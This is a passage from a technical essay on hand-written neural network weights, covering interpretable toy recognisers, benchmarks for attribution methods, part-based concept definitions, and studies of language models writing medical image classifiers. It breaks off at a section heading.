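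**Behaviour that people can derive before any test.** Each window of the recogniser covers 18 pixels. Let d be their total deviation from a perfect stand, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If d₁ of this lies in the upper nine pixels and d₂ in the lower nine, the two filters output ReLU(1 − d₁) and ReLU(1 − d₂). The second layer adds these and subtracts 1, which gives

S = ReLU(1 − d)

for every possible window. If the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, the network therefore responds to one pattern out of 262,144. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ black-and-white images of 12×12 pixels, far too many to test, but the formula covers them all.

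People can use the same formula to compute the smallest change that hides a stand from the network, which is any change totalling 1. Erasing one pixel of ink is enough, and so is shifting all 18 pixels by 15 of the 255 grey levels, although the picture would look nearly the same. With a shift of 14 levels, the network still responds faintly. The network misses a stand drawn at less than 83% contrast. The recogniser is therefore easy to fool even though it is easy to understand. Satkiewicz likewise reports that a network can be interpretable without being robust.

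Such calculations are not always practical. Proving that no small change can alter a network's answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Setting the weights by hand does not remove this difficulty. Any Boolean formula compiles into a network, so deciding whether any input activates a compiled network is at least as hard as satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. The stand recogniser is easy to analyse because its rule is simple.

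A designer can calculate exactly how an edit to one filter affects the classifier, but has to do the calculation for every later unit that uses the filter's output. Suppose the designer wants the recogniser to accept a vertical bar with one wrong pixel and changes the bar filter's bias from −2 to −1.5. The number of accepted patterns rises from one to 521 instead of the intended ten, because the filter now outputs 1.5 for a perfect bar, which is enough to pass the AND in the next layer without any base below the bar. The AND depended on inputs no greater than 1, so capping the filter's output at 1 reduces the number to ten.

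**Fixed weights contain no shortcut learned from data.** A trained network can reach the right answers for unintended reasons. Rudin cites one that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images whose labels depended on objects at the centre and at the edge. The network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge. If many models fit the data equally well, as the Rashomon argument assumes, accuracy doesn't show which one training has found.

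A network that never processes training data can't learn a shortcut from it, but its designer can still write one into a rule. The stand recogniser checks only 18 pixels, so it accepts a capital I. Compiling the rule more carefully wouldn't fix this, because the rule itself omits the other pixels.

### Grading attribution methods

The clearest practical use of hand-set networks so far is grading attribution methods, which is why Brandt and colleagues built theirs. They calculated the correct heat maps by working backwards from the class score. An AND or a NOT passes its full influence to each of its inputs, while an OR divides it among the active ones. At the first layer, they multiplied the influence by the part detector's weights and then by the pixel values. Some pixels contribute negatively because each detector has a negative weight over a grey pixel that belongs to the part.

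They compared these maps with the output of 14 attribution methods, after scaling both to the range from −1 to 1. *Completeness* resembles recall. It is 1 minus the average error on the pixels that truly contributed. *Compactness* resembles precision, and is the share of the attribution that falls on such pixels:

compactness = T / (T + F)

T is the sum of 1 minus the error for each correctly marked pixel, and F is the sum of the errors for wrongly marked pixels. Both measures can be restricted to the pixels that raised the class score or to those that lowered it. Guided Backpropagation traces each pixel's influence back through the network but discards negative signals. SmoothGrad averages the results from noisy copies of an image.

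| Method | Compactness, positive pixels | Completeness, positive pixels | Compactness, negative pixels | Completeness, negative pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad identify evidence for a class fairly reliably, but by this measure, more than half of what they marked as evidence against a class was wrong. Grad-CAM scores 1.00 for compactness because the definition gives that score to any method that never marks a pixel as evidence against a class. Its completeness score of 0.19 is more informative.

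Integrated Gradients, which adds up a pixel's influence as the image changes from a black baseline to its final form, did best overall. Brandt and colleagues caution that this baseline happens to suit classes that require something to be present. No method fully explained the class that requires a concept to be absent from four cells, so a person relying on the heat maps would miss a reason stated in the class definition. The relevant units are inactive when the concept is absent, and most methods pass nothing back through an inactive ReLU.

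Zhang and colleagues built a larger network by hand, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour. To recognise the value 127, it checks whether the input exceeds 126 and whether it exceeds 127, and subtracts the second result from the first. It then combines the results for red, green and blue with an AND. The tests again showed sign errors, as DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for a colour with evidence against it. Integrated Gradients passed only when its baseline was the true background, a very dark grey (20 out of 255), and failed with the usual black baseline.

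Zhang and colleagues also tested a common way to grade attribution methods when the correct answers are unknown. The test inserts pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how the output changes. Its ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking. When they added channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.02.

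In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a software package of small tests, each for one kind of behaviour. Their hand-built networks for tabular data include some that compute AND and OR. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT made no errors on either function, while KernelSHAP, which fits a simple linear model around each input, had errors of about 0.35 on both. Another test exposed a fault in a popular software library. DeepLIFT should have assigned zero to inputs that had no effect on the prediction, but its error averaged 62.9. They traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied at the wrong point, and correcting it brought the error to zero. The fault would have been much harder to diagnose on a trained network, where it is not known how the network reaches its predictions.

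These scores may not carry over to trained networks. When one input cancelled another, three gradient-based methods had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.06 to 0.11 on trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over several units, so some signal still gets through.

More recent benchmarks use trained models again, so they need other ways to establish the correct answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on busy backgrounds that don't predict the class, and assumes that the trained network uses the shapes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a safer protocol for text, in which researchers plant a shortcut in the data and verify that the model uses it before they evaluate any method.

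Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measured what a trained model uses. They removed one part at a time, such as the wings, from silhouettes of artificial birds and recorded how much the output changed. The original training images included birds with missing parts, so the altered images were not unusual for the model. They tested nine explanation methods on images, time series and tables, and none was consistently faithful. On images, no method scored above 0.38 out of 1 for similarity to the correct map. Integrated Gradients reached that score but did no better than chance on a second measure. The metrics differ from those of Brandt and colleagues, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a high score on a small hand-built network is not enough to recommend a method for trained ones. A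 low score is more useful, because a method that fails where the answer is simple and known gives little reason to trust it elsewhere.

### Photographs, size and ordinary code

One objection to hand-set weights is that they show which pixel values a network accepts, but not how well it recognises real objects. Under the formula S = ReLU(1 − d), the stand recogniser accepts a grid of numbers when its total deviation d is below 1. The number of photographs of real stands that meet this condition depends on cameras, lighting and the shapes of stands, none of which appear in the weights. A proof about the network can therefore establish what the rule accepts, but checking whether the rule fits real stands requires testing it on photographs.

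A trained network also needs testing on photographs, but the hand-built one is easier to diagnose after a failure. For each photograph it rejects, a designer can list the 18 deviations and find out whether the base was too faint or the bar had moved. This makes repairs easier to plan, though it doesn't make the network accurate.

Size is a harder problem for transparency. Lipton argued that no type of model is transparent in itself, since a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Satkiewicz writes that systems of hand-designed features quickly become too complex to be feasible. A single part of an object can need dozens of filters to cover its sizes and angles, and a realistic object has many parts.

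Compiling helps because people can read the definition instead of the weights. Nobody would inspect the 675,033 parameters of Zhang and colleagues' network one by one, but a few formulas describe its colour detector, and the rest of the network counts pixels. Such a network is no longer simulatable, though it remains decomposable. Readers have to rely on the compiler, or check it on networks small enough to test exhaustively. Reading the definition works while it stays short. If it has to grow to cover every unusual wheel or camera angle, it becomes as hard to read as the weights.

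The remaining objection is that an ordinary program would be just as clear. The whole stand recogniser is equivalent to one statement in Python, given a function that adds up pixel differences:

```
any(deviation(image, stand, i, j) < 1
    for i in range(7) for j in range(10))
```

This program is easier to read than 29 numbers in three filters. A program can also count objects, compare heights and store a colour in a variable, all of which are awkward or impossible in the networks described so far.

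A network is the better choice when the work requires layers or gradients. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that rule-based classifiers can test only attribution methods that use inputs and outputs alone. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer and Guided Backpropagation needs gradients, so neither can run on the Python program. Gradients also allow a designer to continue training from the rules, as KBANN does, or to place a fixed rule above part detectors that are still learning. The program is the better tool for someone who only wants to find stands in clean 12×12 images.

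## Whether a visual concept can be defined by its parts

The designer of the stand recogniser also decided what counts as a stand. Words such as "bicycle", "chair" and "zebra" already have meanings, and a hand-written definition has to match them. A definition by parts can do this only if three assumptions hold:

1. The concept has conditions that every instance meets and nothing else does.
2. These conditions concern parts and their arrangement.
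3. A detector can find each part without first knowing what the whole object is.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The *classical theory* of concepts holds that a concept is defined by a set of conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes these as individually necessary and jointly sufficient, meaning that every instance meets each condition and anything that meets all of them is an instance. In a network, such a definition is an AND of its conditions. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) is "bachelor", which combines "unmarried" and "man". Philosophers have found very few such definitions, and none that everyone accepts. They traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier challenged this in 1963, and dozens of papers since have not produced an agreed replacement.

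Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what card games, board games and ball games all have in common. He found only overlapping similarities, like those in build, eye colour and gait among relatives, and called this pattern *family resemblance*.

An AND of features can't define a concept based on family resemblance, but other logical rules may. Suppose four objects have the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD. No feature is common to all four, but the rule "at least three of A, B, C and D" accepts them all. A chain such as ABCD, BCDE, CDEF, DEFG, EFGH is harder, because its first and last members share nothing. A 4-of-8 rule accepts all five members, but also the other 65 combinations of four features. An OR of five ANDs rejects those 65, but it also rejects the next member of the chain, FGHI. Wittgenstein dismissed such lists of alternatives as playing with words,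 since they don't describe anything the members share. A classifier can work without a shared feature, but its designer has to anticipate members that nobody has listed yet.

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) studied six everyday categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit. They chose 20 members of each category and had 400 students each list the attributes of six items. In four categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. Three of those four attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, also applied to many things outside the category.

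Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of category members that had it, then added up the weights for each item, which is the kind of sum a threshold unit computes. The resulting ranking closely matched people's typicality ratings, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. They didn't use the sums to separate members from non-members, so a designer can't use their result to set the threshold.

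They also found a likely reason definitions seem easier to write than they are. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and zero. People who hear a category's name think of its best examples, which do share many attributes, and conclude that all members must. A designer who writes a rule from memory could easily make the same mistake and exclude the unusual cases.

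The classical theory is consistent with the typicality findings but does nothing to explain them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Disagreement over membership is a more direct problem for the theory. In the experiment behind *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged 540 pairs, such as "apple, fruit", in two sessions. They agreed about clear cases, but on less clear ones, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers between sessions. Noba's *Categories and Concepts* describes similar results by the psychologist James Hampton. People barely counted sinks as kitchen utensils and barely excluded sponges, and there was no obvious break between members and non-members.

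No rule with a sharp boundary can match the judgments of people who classify the same thing differently at different times. But Wittgenstein wrote that anyone may draw a boundary where none exists, and a designer can draw one for a particular purpose. The rule then specifies what the classifier will accept rather than what the word has always meant.

The main alternative to the classical theory is the *prototype theory*, which says that something falls under a concept if it has enough of the concept's properties. This is a k-of-n rule, so it compiles as easily as an AND. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of objection to the theory. One is that prototypes don't combine neatly. People think of a pet fish as brightly coloured, for instance, although neither the "pet" prototype nor the "fish" prototype has that property. A designer therefore can't always build the rule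 for a combined concept from the rules for its components. The other is that prototypes don't account for people's considered judgements about what falls under a concept. Even children say that a dog remains a dog after surgery to make it look like a raccoon. This is a problem for a theory of the mind, but no image classifier, trained or hand-built, could tell from a photograph that the animal was still a dog.

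Narrower categories are more promising. Rosch and Mervis repeated their test with 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. Many more attributes were common to all the chairs than to all furniture, although many others applied to only some chairs.

### Parts, texture, material and function

The best psychological support for defining concepts by their parts comes from *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984). Tversky and Hemenway sorted the attributes that people list for objects into parts and everything else. Parts made up 20% of the attributes for broad categories such as furniture, 64% for middle-level categories such as table, and 60% for narrow ones such as card table. They suggest that parts matter at the middle level because a part's name usually describes both a shape and a use. For instance, a handle is long and thin, and people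 grasp it.

The same work also shows the limits of defining a concept by its parts. Narrow categories of the same object usually share their parts and differ in other ways. For example, people added that a Delicious apple is red, crisp, shiny and tasty, compared with apples in general. The count of parts also includes some materials, since people listing the parts of a screwdriver often wrote "wood" and "metal" instead of "handle" and "blade". For chairs, Tversky and Hemenway consider being able to sit on the object at least as important as its having a chair's shape.

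Part lists written for real classifiers also fail to distinguish some concepts. *HOLMES* (Dibitonto, Garcea et al., 2024) explains a trained classifier's output in terms of an object's parts, using lists taken from existing databases and limited to the larger parts. A hammer and a hatchet both have a handle and a head. Twelve kinds of cat, from the Siamese to the lion, share the list "head, tail, legs, fur, feet". The zebra has the same list as the sorrel, a reddish-brown horse. The motorbike's list has everything on the bicycle's list (saddle, wheels and handlebars) plus a headlight. The lists don't need to be sufficient definitions to help explain a classifier, but a zebra detector built from them alone would also accept horses.

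Some of these gaps are easy to fill. Stripes are bars repeated at short intervals, so a filter can detect them. A rule for "zebra" can then require stripes alongside the legs and head. This definition includes texture as well as parts, but it compiles in the same way.

Concepts that depend on function or context are harder to define by their parts. Whether a person can sit on a flat surface depends on its height and strength, and a photograph shows neither directly. A groom may have the same visible parts as any other man in a suit, and only the wedding distinguishes him. A rule could test for a nearby bride or bouquet, which often accompany a groom but are not conditions for being one.

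### Finding a part before the whole

A circle in a photograph may be a wheel, a plate or a clock face, and people often can't identify such a fragment without its surroundings. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people no longer recognised the object. Near that limit, a slight reduction lowered the share of people who answered correctly by 0.71 on average. The drop was only 0.14 for computer vision systems, but the researchers tested them on the crops that marked the limit for people, which makes the comparison less informative about machines.

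How well people recognise part of a face can depend on the rest of the face. In 1993 the psychologists James Tanaka and Martha Farah had people study faces and later identify single features. People recognised a nose 65% of the time on its own and 77% of the time within the studied face. For parts of houses, the figures were 81% alone and 79% within the house. The advantage for faces disappeared when the features were scrambled, so it came from their normal arrangement. Houses therefore seem easier to define by their parts than faces.

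A designer can weaken the third assumption instead of dropping it. The part detector then only has to find circles, and the next layer of the rule classifies a circle as a wheel if a frame and a second circle are in the right places. Because the detector also responds to plates and clocks, the rest of the rule has to exclude more circles that aren't wheels.

Geometry can also divide an object into parts without any knowledge of what the object is. The experiments in *Does exposure within an experiment affect the influence of familiar parts versus wholes on figure assignment?* divide an outline at successive minima of curvature, roughly the points where it bends inwards most sharply. Rearranging the pieces without altering them greatly changes how familiar the object looks. But these pieces don't necessarily match the named parts, such as "saddle", that people use in definitions.

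Each part in a definition needs its own definition. If a bicycle has wheels, somebody has to define "wheel", perhaps as a tyre, a rim, a hub and spokes, and then define each of those. This regress ends at small filters like the 3×3 bar detector, because the network's input is pixels, but every level adds alternatives that the definition must cover. Some wheels have spokes and others are solid, and a wheel seen at an angle appears as an ellipse.

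Dibitonto and colleagues stopped dividing parts into smaller parts early. They kept a cat's head as a part, discarded the mouth and whiskers because these lie inside the head, and trained a detector on pictures of heads. Pictures of single parts can be hard to obtain. A web search for "butterfly head" tends to return whole butterflies, so the researchers left out small animals. They measured the part detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The average F1 was 0.9 for parts cut from photographs with hand-drawn boxes and 0.7 for parts collected from the web, and it was lower for objects with more parts. Trained detectors for named parts therefore work fairly well, but they are far from the exact zeros and ones that a simple AND needs.

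### When part detectors make mistakes

Suppose a rule defines a bicycle by five parts: two wheels, handlebars, a saddle and pedals. Each detector finds its part 95% of the time and responds wrongly 5% of the time when the part is absent. If the errors are independent, an AND recognises a complete bicycle with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A 4-of-5 rule also accepts the five cases in which exactly one detector fails:

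0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.98

The looser rule nearly eliminates the misses but raises more false alarms. On a background with none of the parts, the AND gives a false alarm with probability 0.05⁵, or about 0.3 in a million. The probability for the 4-of-5 rule is 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 30 in a million, which is about a hundred times as high. If the network applies the rule at 10,000 independent positions, the AND gives a false alarm in 0.3% of empty images and the 4-of-5 rule in 26%.

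Lookalikes are a bigger problem. A motorbike really has four of the five parts and lacks only pedals.

| Rule | Bicycles accepted | Empty positions accepted, per million | Motorbikes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 77.4% | 0.3 | 4.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 97.7% | 30 | 82.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.9% | 1,158 | 98.7% |

Giving the parts unequal weights helps distinguish bicycles from motorbikes. With a weight of 2 for pedals, 1 for each other part and a threshold of 4.5, the rule requires the pedals and at least three of the other four parts. It accepts 94% of bicycles and only 5% of motorbikes. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations* similarly argues that a hammer's metal head should bring the whole tool to mind more readily than its handle does.

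Dibitonto and colleagues found that parts also differ in importance for a trained classifier. They covered one part at a time with grey and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. The average drop was 49% on one set of photographs and 42% on the other. An AND rule would lose all confidence when any part was covered, while a 4-of-5 rule would lose none when only one was. Covering the most important part lowered confidence by 82% and 73% on the two sets respectively. The average drop from covering it ranged by class from 23% for zebras to 95% for Persian cats. The zebra figure may be low because a zebra with one part covered still has stripes everywhere else. The grey areas didn't isolate single parts exactly, since those for legs and hooves could be almost the same and some included background.

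The calculation above assumes that detection errors are independent. In photographs, darkness or blur affects all the parts at once, and the two wheels share one detector. If the misses always coincide, both the AND and the 4-of-5 rule recognise 95% of bicycles. If they never coincide, the AND recognises 75% and the 4-of-5 rule 100%. Shared errors have a larger effect on false alarms. If a fence with round ornaments caused false detections of all five parts whenever it caused one, the false alarm rate would be 5% under either rule, instead of at most 30 in a million.

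Defining parts by smaller parts compounds these effects. If each of the five parts is an AND of five smaller parts, each with a 95% detector, the whole rule needs 25 correct detections and succeeds only 28% of the time. With 4-of-5 rules at both levels, the success rate rises to 99.5%. That improvement also depends on the detections being independent, which is least plausible for the pieces of a single wheel.

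### Arrangement, and a classifier that ignores it

A rule that only lists parts accepts a scrambled face or a dismantled bike. A rule for faces can exclude the scrambled ones by requiring the eyes to be above the nose and the nose above the mouth. Psychologists distinguish this basic layout from the exact distances between features. A rule for faces in general can allow those distances to vary widely, but identifying one person's face would require measuring them.

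Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how much the arrangement of an image's parts matters for classifying ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their trained network, BagNet, is a variant of the widely used ResNet-50. It replaces most of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so each unit in the last convolutional layer covers only a small patch of the image, at most 33 pixels square in the largest version. BagNet calculates how strongly each patch supports each category and averages this evidence over the whole image, so the position of a patch doesn't affect the result.

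BagNet ranked the correct category among its top five for 87.6% of the images when it used patches of 33×33 pixels, each about 2% of a 224×224 image. With patches of 17×17 pixels it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The strength of the evidence from each patch also mattered little, since reducing it to a yes or no for each category kept accuracy within three or four percentage points of the original at suitable thresholds.

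Most of the evidence came from the objects themselves, and BagNet largely ignored backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer. But a patch could be strong evidence without showing any part of the object. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Other clues belonged to the object but were not specific to it, such as the edge between suit and neck that BagNet used to recognise grooms. Patches could also mislead when seen in isolation. BagNet labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edge of a sliced cucumber looked like an apple.

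Conventional networks may partly work the same way as BagNet. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images into textures that kept the local patterns but destroyed the overall shapes. People found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The scrambling method doesn't work for ResNet or DenseNet, two deeper designs, and in another test, distant parts of the image influenced each other more in deeper networks. The comparison with BagNet is therefore strongest for VGG-16.

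These results show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without checking how distant parts fit together. Short-range arrangement may still matter, since a patch of 33 pixels can contain a whole beak or eye. The results don't show that a bicycle is merely a collection of wheels. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a classifier stronger evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photo of a bicycle would. Such pictures are presumably too rare in ImageNet for this mistake to lower accuracy much. For the same reason, a hand-written rule that correctly rejects loose wheels would gain almost nothing on this benchmark, and it would lose points on every close-up that leaves out part of the object.

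### Deformable part models

The best reply to the charge of brittleness is to score parts instead of requiring them. *Deformable part models* are object detectors that build on "pictorial structures" from the 1970s. Each model has a coarse filter for the whole object, called the root filter, and several finer filters for parts. Every part has an expected position relative to the root. It may lie elsewhere, but the model subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance. For an object at position s, the score is

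score(s) = R(s) + Σₚ max over q of [ Fₚ(q) − dₚ(s + vₚ − q) ] + c

R is the root filter's output, Fₚ(q) is the output of part filter p at position q, vₚ is the part's expected offset from the root, dₚ is the penalty and c is a bias. A missing or displaced part lowers the score, but strong evidence from other parts can make up for it.

The stand recogniser, for example, requires a horizontal bar, the base, exactly three rows below the vertical one. If the network instead subtracts a penalty of 0.1r² for a base displaced by r pixels, then with a perfect vertical bar it outputs 1 for a base in the right place, 0.9 for one that is a pixel off, 0.6 at two pixels and 0.1 at three. A base four pixels away counts as missing. A second base doesn't raise the output, because the model keeps only the best position.

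Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the whole calculation can be written as a convolutional network with a fixed number of layers:

1. Ordinary convolutions apply the root filter and the part filters.
2. *Distance transform pooling* finds the best position for each part after the penalty. Ordinary max pooling is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside a window and infinite outside it.
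3. An "object geometry" filter adds the root and part scores. It contains a single 1 for each map, at the expected offset, and zeros elsewhere.
4. If the object has several subtypes, such as side views and front views of a car, each has its own model and the network takes the highest score.

The third step uses the same mechanism as the stand recogniser's second layer. A designer could also set the second step by hand. For the stand, the network would make 29 copies of the horizontal-bar map, one for each offset of up to three pixels, subtract each offset's penalty from its copy, and take the maximum.

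The construction works for concept definitions in which each part depends only on the root, and for some more complex ones, but not for those in which the relations between parts form a loop. A rule that ties the front wheel to the back wheel, and both to the frame, forms such a loop. Finding the best positions for all three then generally takes repeated approximation, which a network of fixed depth cannot reproduce exactly.

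These detectors also aren't written by hand, because training sets their part filters and penalties. Only the zeros and ones of the geometry filter follow a fixed pattern, and Girshick and colleagues note that training could set those too. The later detector in *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* (2017) learns its parts without part labels, so nothing ensures that one of them is a wheel.

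Girshick and colleagues also measured how much the parts contribute. They tested detectors on photographs of 20 kinds of object and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. With hand-designed features that record the directions of edges, adding eight parts raised the score from 25.2 to 33.7. With features from a trained network, adding eight parts raised it only from 43.3 to 44.4. A model that had no explicit parts but let the learned features shift slightly reached 45.2. Girshick and colleagues suggest that the learned features already act as parts, since some respond to a cat's head or a quarter of a circle. Allowing this last model two subtypes instead of one raised its score from 39.9 to 45.1, a larger gain than explicit parts had produced with learned features.

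Explicit parts therefore helped most where the features were simple, as they are in a hand-built network. But learned features without any parts still scored almost ten points higher than hand-designed features with eight parts.

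## Hand-written classifiers tested on real images

In November 2026, several groups tested image classifiers on images including X-rays, handwritten digits and colour photographs. Language models wrote all the weights, including the filters, which deformable part models get from training.

### Weight-space programming

These tests followed *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post published on 2 November by four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). The post introduced the name *weight-space programming* for having a language model read, write or edit a network's weights directly, without gradient descent. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a network of 20,486 weights for the game Breakout in a single reply, without tools. The network averaged 517 points, against 25 for a network of the same design that the researchers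 had trained by reinforcement learning. Goworek and colleagues reproduced the result but consider the trained network a weak baseline, because others report scores near 680 with the same training method.

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorted the post's eight experiments by the strength of their evidence. The game networks are among the better supported, with 1,000 test games each, though Astra wrote only one network per game. By contrast, the claim that Astra can tell what a network does from its weights rests mainly on seven correct answers. In Maier's view, Astra designed a program and then compiled it into weights.

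Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argued that a good human researcher could do everything in the post. People already knew how to express a simple program as a network, and some had done it by hand. Goedecke compared writing weights to writing machine code, which is impressive, but source code and a compiler are better tools.

Breakout suits this approach because its input is a grid of zeros and ones. Its rules also exist as source code that the language model can read, whereas no source code specifies what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray.

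### Medical classifiers written without images

Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write classifiers for seven medical tasks. They fixed the network in advance. Its input is a greyscale image of 28×28 pixels, with values from −1 for black to 1 for white, and it has three steps:

1. Ten 3×3 filters with biases and ReLU produce ten feature maps.
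2. Average pooling over blocks of 4×4 pixels reduces each map to a grid of 7×7 cells.
3. Each class has a read-out with 490 weights and a bias.

With n outputs, the network has 100 + 491n weights and biases, which is 591 for a yes-or-no question and 6,974 for the largest task. Lindholz and colleagues chose a single convolutional layer so that each of these numbers has a direct meaning. For example, a read-out weight sets how much one filter's response in one part of the image counts for or against a class. However, the network can only add up evidence at fixed places, because it has no layer that could test a relation such as "three rows below" wherever the object appears.

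Both language models received the same prompt for each task. The prompt named the dataset and classes, quoted the official description, and explained the network and scoring. The models received no images, tools or feedback. They had to describe their design and write all the weights in a single reply. Each model did this three times per task.

One of Opus's answers for breast ultrasound shows how a definition becomes weights and biases. It counts a large dark area in the centre as evidence of a malignant mass, and bright tissue there as evidence against one. Its darkness filter has nine weights of −1/9 and a bias of −0.3, so it responds where the average of nine pixels is below −0.3, or about 89 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The read-out weight for this filter is −0.3 in each of the nine central cells. The output has a bias of 1.2, and a positive total means "normal or benign".

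Suppose the local average is −0.8, a very dark grey, in all nine central cells. The filter outputs 0.5 in each, and together they contribute 9 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = −1.35. If nothing else contributes, the total is −0.15 and the network classifies the image as malignant. With only eight dark cells, the total is zero. The read-out is therefore a threshold unit with graded inputs, and the language model had to guess how dark and large a typical tumour would appear.

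### AUC and the results

Lindholz and colleagues scored the networks by *AUC* (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of positive images that pass the threshold for a positive answer against the share of negative images that pass it, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

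Suppose two images with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.6, and two without score 0.7 and 0.2. The image with pneumonia scores higher in three of the four pairs that contain one of each, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value well below 0.5 means the network ranks the classes the wrong way round. For tasks with several classes or findings, the AUC is the average over them.

The comparison included MedSigLIP, a trained model whose image part has about 400 million parameters. It matches each image with short descriptions of the classes, so it needs no labelled examples of the task. Lindholz and colleagues also trained their own small network with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, on 256 labelled images and on the full training set, capped at 20,000 images.

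| Task | Written by Opus | Written by Astra | MedSigLIP | Trained, 256 labels | Trained, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 findings on chest X-rays | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.553 | 0.654 |
| Pneumonia on children's X-rays | 0.822 | 0.854 | 0.273 | 0.914 | 0.934 |
| Malignant mass on breast ultrasound | 0.670 | 0.677 | 0.643 | 0.820 | 0.841 |
| 11 organs on CT, horizontal slices | 0.782 | 0.763 | 0.656 | 0.896 | 0.982 |
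| 11 organs on CT, front-on slices | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.908 | 0.983 |
| 11 organs on CT, side-on slices | 0.759 | 0.721 | 0.618 | 0.875 | 0.957 |
| **Mean of these six** | 0.719 | 0.711 | 0.588 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
| Direction of a bent uterus on MRI | 0.764 | 0.136 | 0.818 | 0.996 (117 labels) | – |

The hand-written networks beat chance on all of the first six tasks and beat MedSigLIP on all but the chest findings. The means exaggerate their lead, however, because MedSigLIP ranked the pneumonia images backwards. On the other five tasks, its mean is 0.651, against 0.699 for Opus and 0.682 for Astra. MedSigLIP was also at a disadvantage because its inputs were tiny images that had been enlarged.

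Training on 256 labelled images gave a mean score about 11 points above that of the written networks. On the chest findings, the gap to the networks Opus wrote almost disappeared, but even training on the full set yielded only 0.654, so the network is probably too small for the task. On the organ tasks, training on the full set brought the same network to between 0.957 and 0.983, so weights that almost solve these tasks exist, but neither language model produced them. The models lacked information about how the organs look in these images.

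### Written and trained weights compared

The hand-written and trained classifiers differ in much the same way as the written and trained Breakout networks. In Opus's networks, between 22% and 94% of the weights are exactly zero, and each network uses only 8 to 145 distinct values, such as 0.25 and 0.5. Astra's networks have fewer zeros but also repeat a small set of values. The networks trained on 256 labels contain 554 to 2,865 distinct values, none of them zero. For the uterus task, Opus wrote four filters for edges at different angles and left the other six empty. Astra filled all ten with textbook filters for lines, edges and spots. The trained filters are smooth mixtures that match no textbook filter.

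To compare which parts of an image the written and trained networks use, Lindholz and colleagues calculated how much each of the 49 grid cells contributed to a class in test images of that class, compared with other test images. They then correlated the written networks' maps of these contributions with the trained networks' maps, using the first of each language model's three networks. A correlation of 1 means the same pattern, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse pattern.

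| Class | Opus and trained network | Astra and trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Malignant breast mass | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| Left kidney | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Liver | −0.02 | −0.37 |
| Bent uterus | 0.34 | −0.48 |

Agreement tends to be higher where a finding has a typical location. For the organs, the trained network relied on where an organ lies in the image, while Opus relied on coarse features of whole regions. But a hand-written network can also work when it uses different evidence from the trained network. Astra's map for breast masses has almost nothing in common with the trained network's map, yet Astra's three networks for that task scored slightly higher on average than Opus's.

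### The uterus task and a wrong assumption

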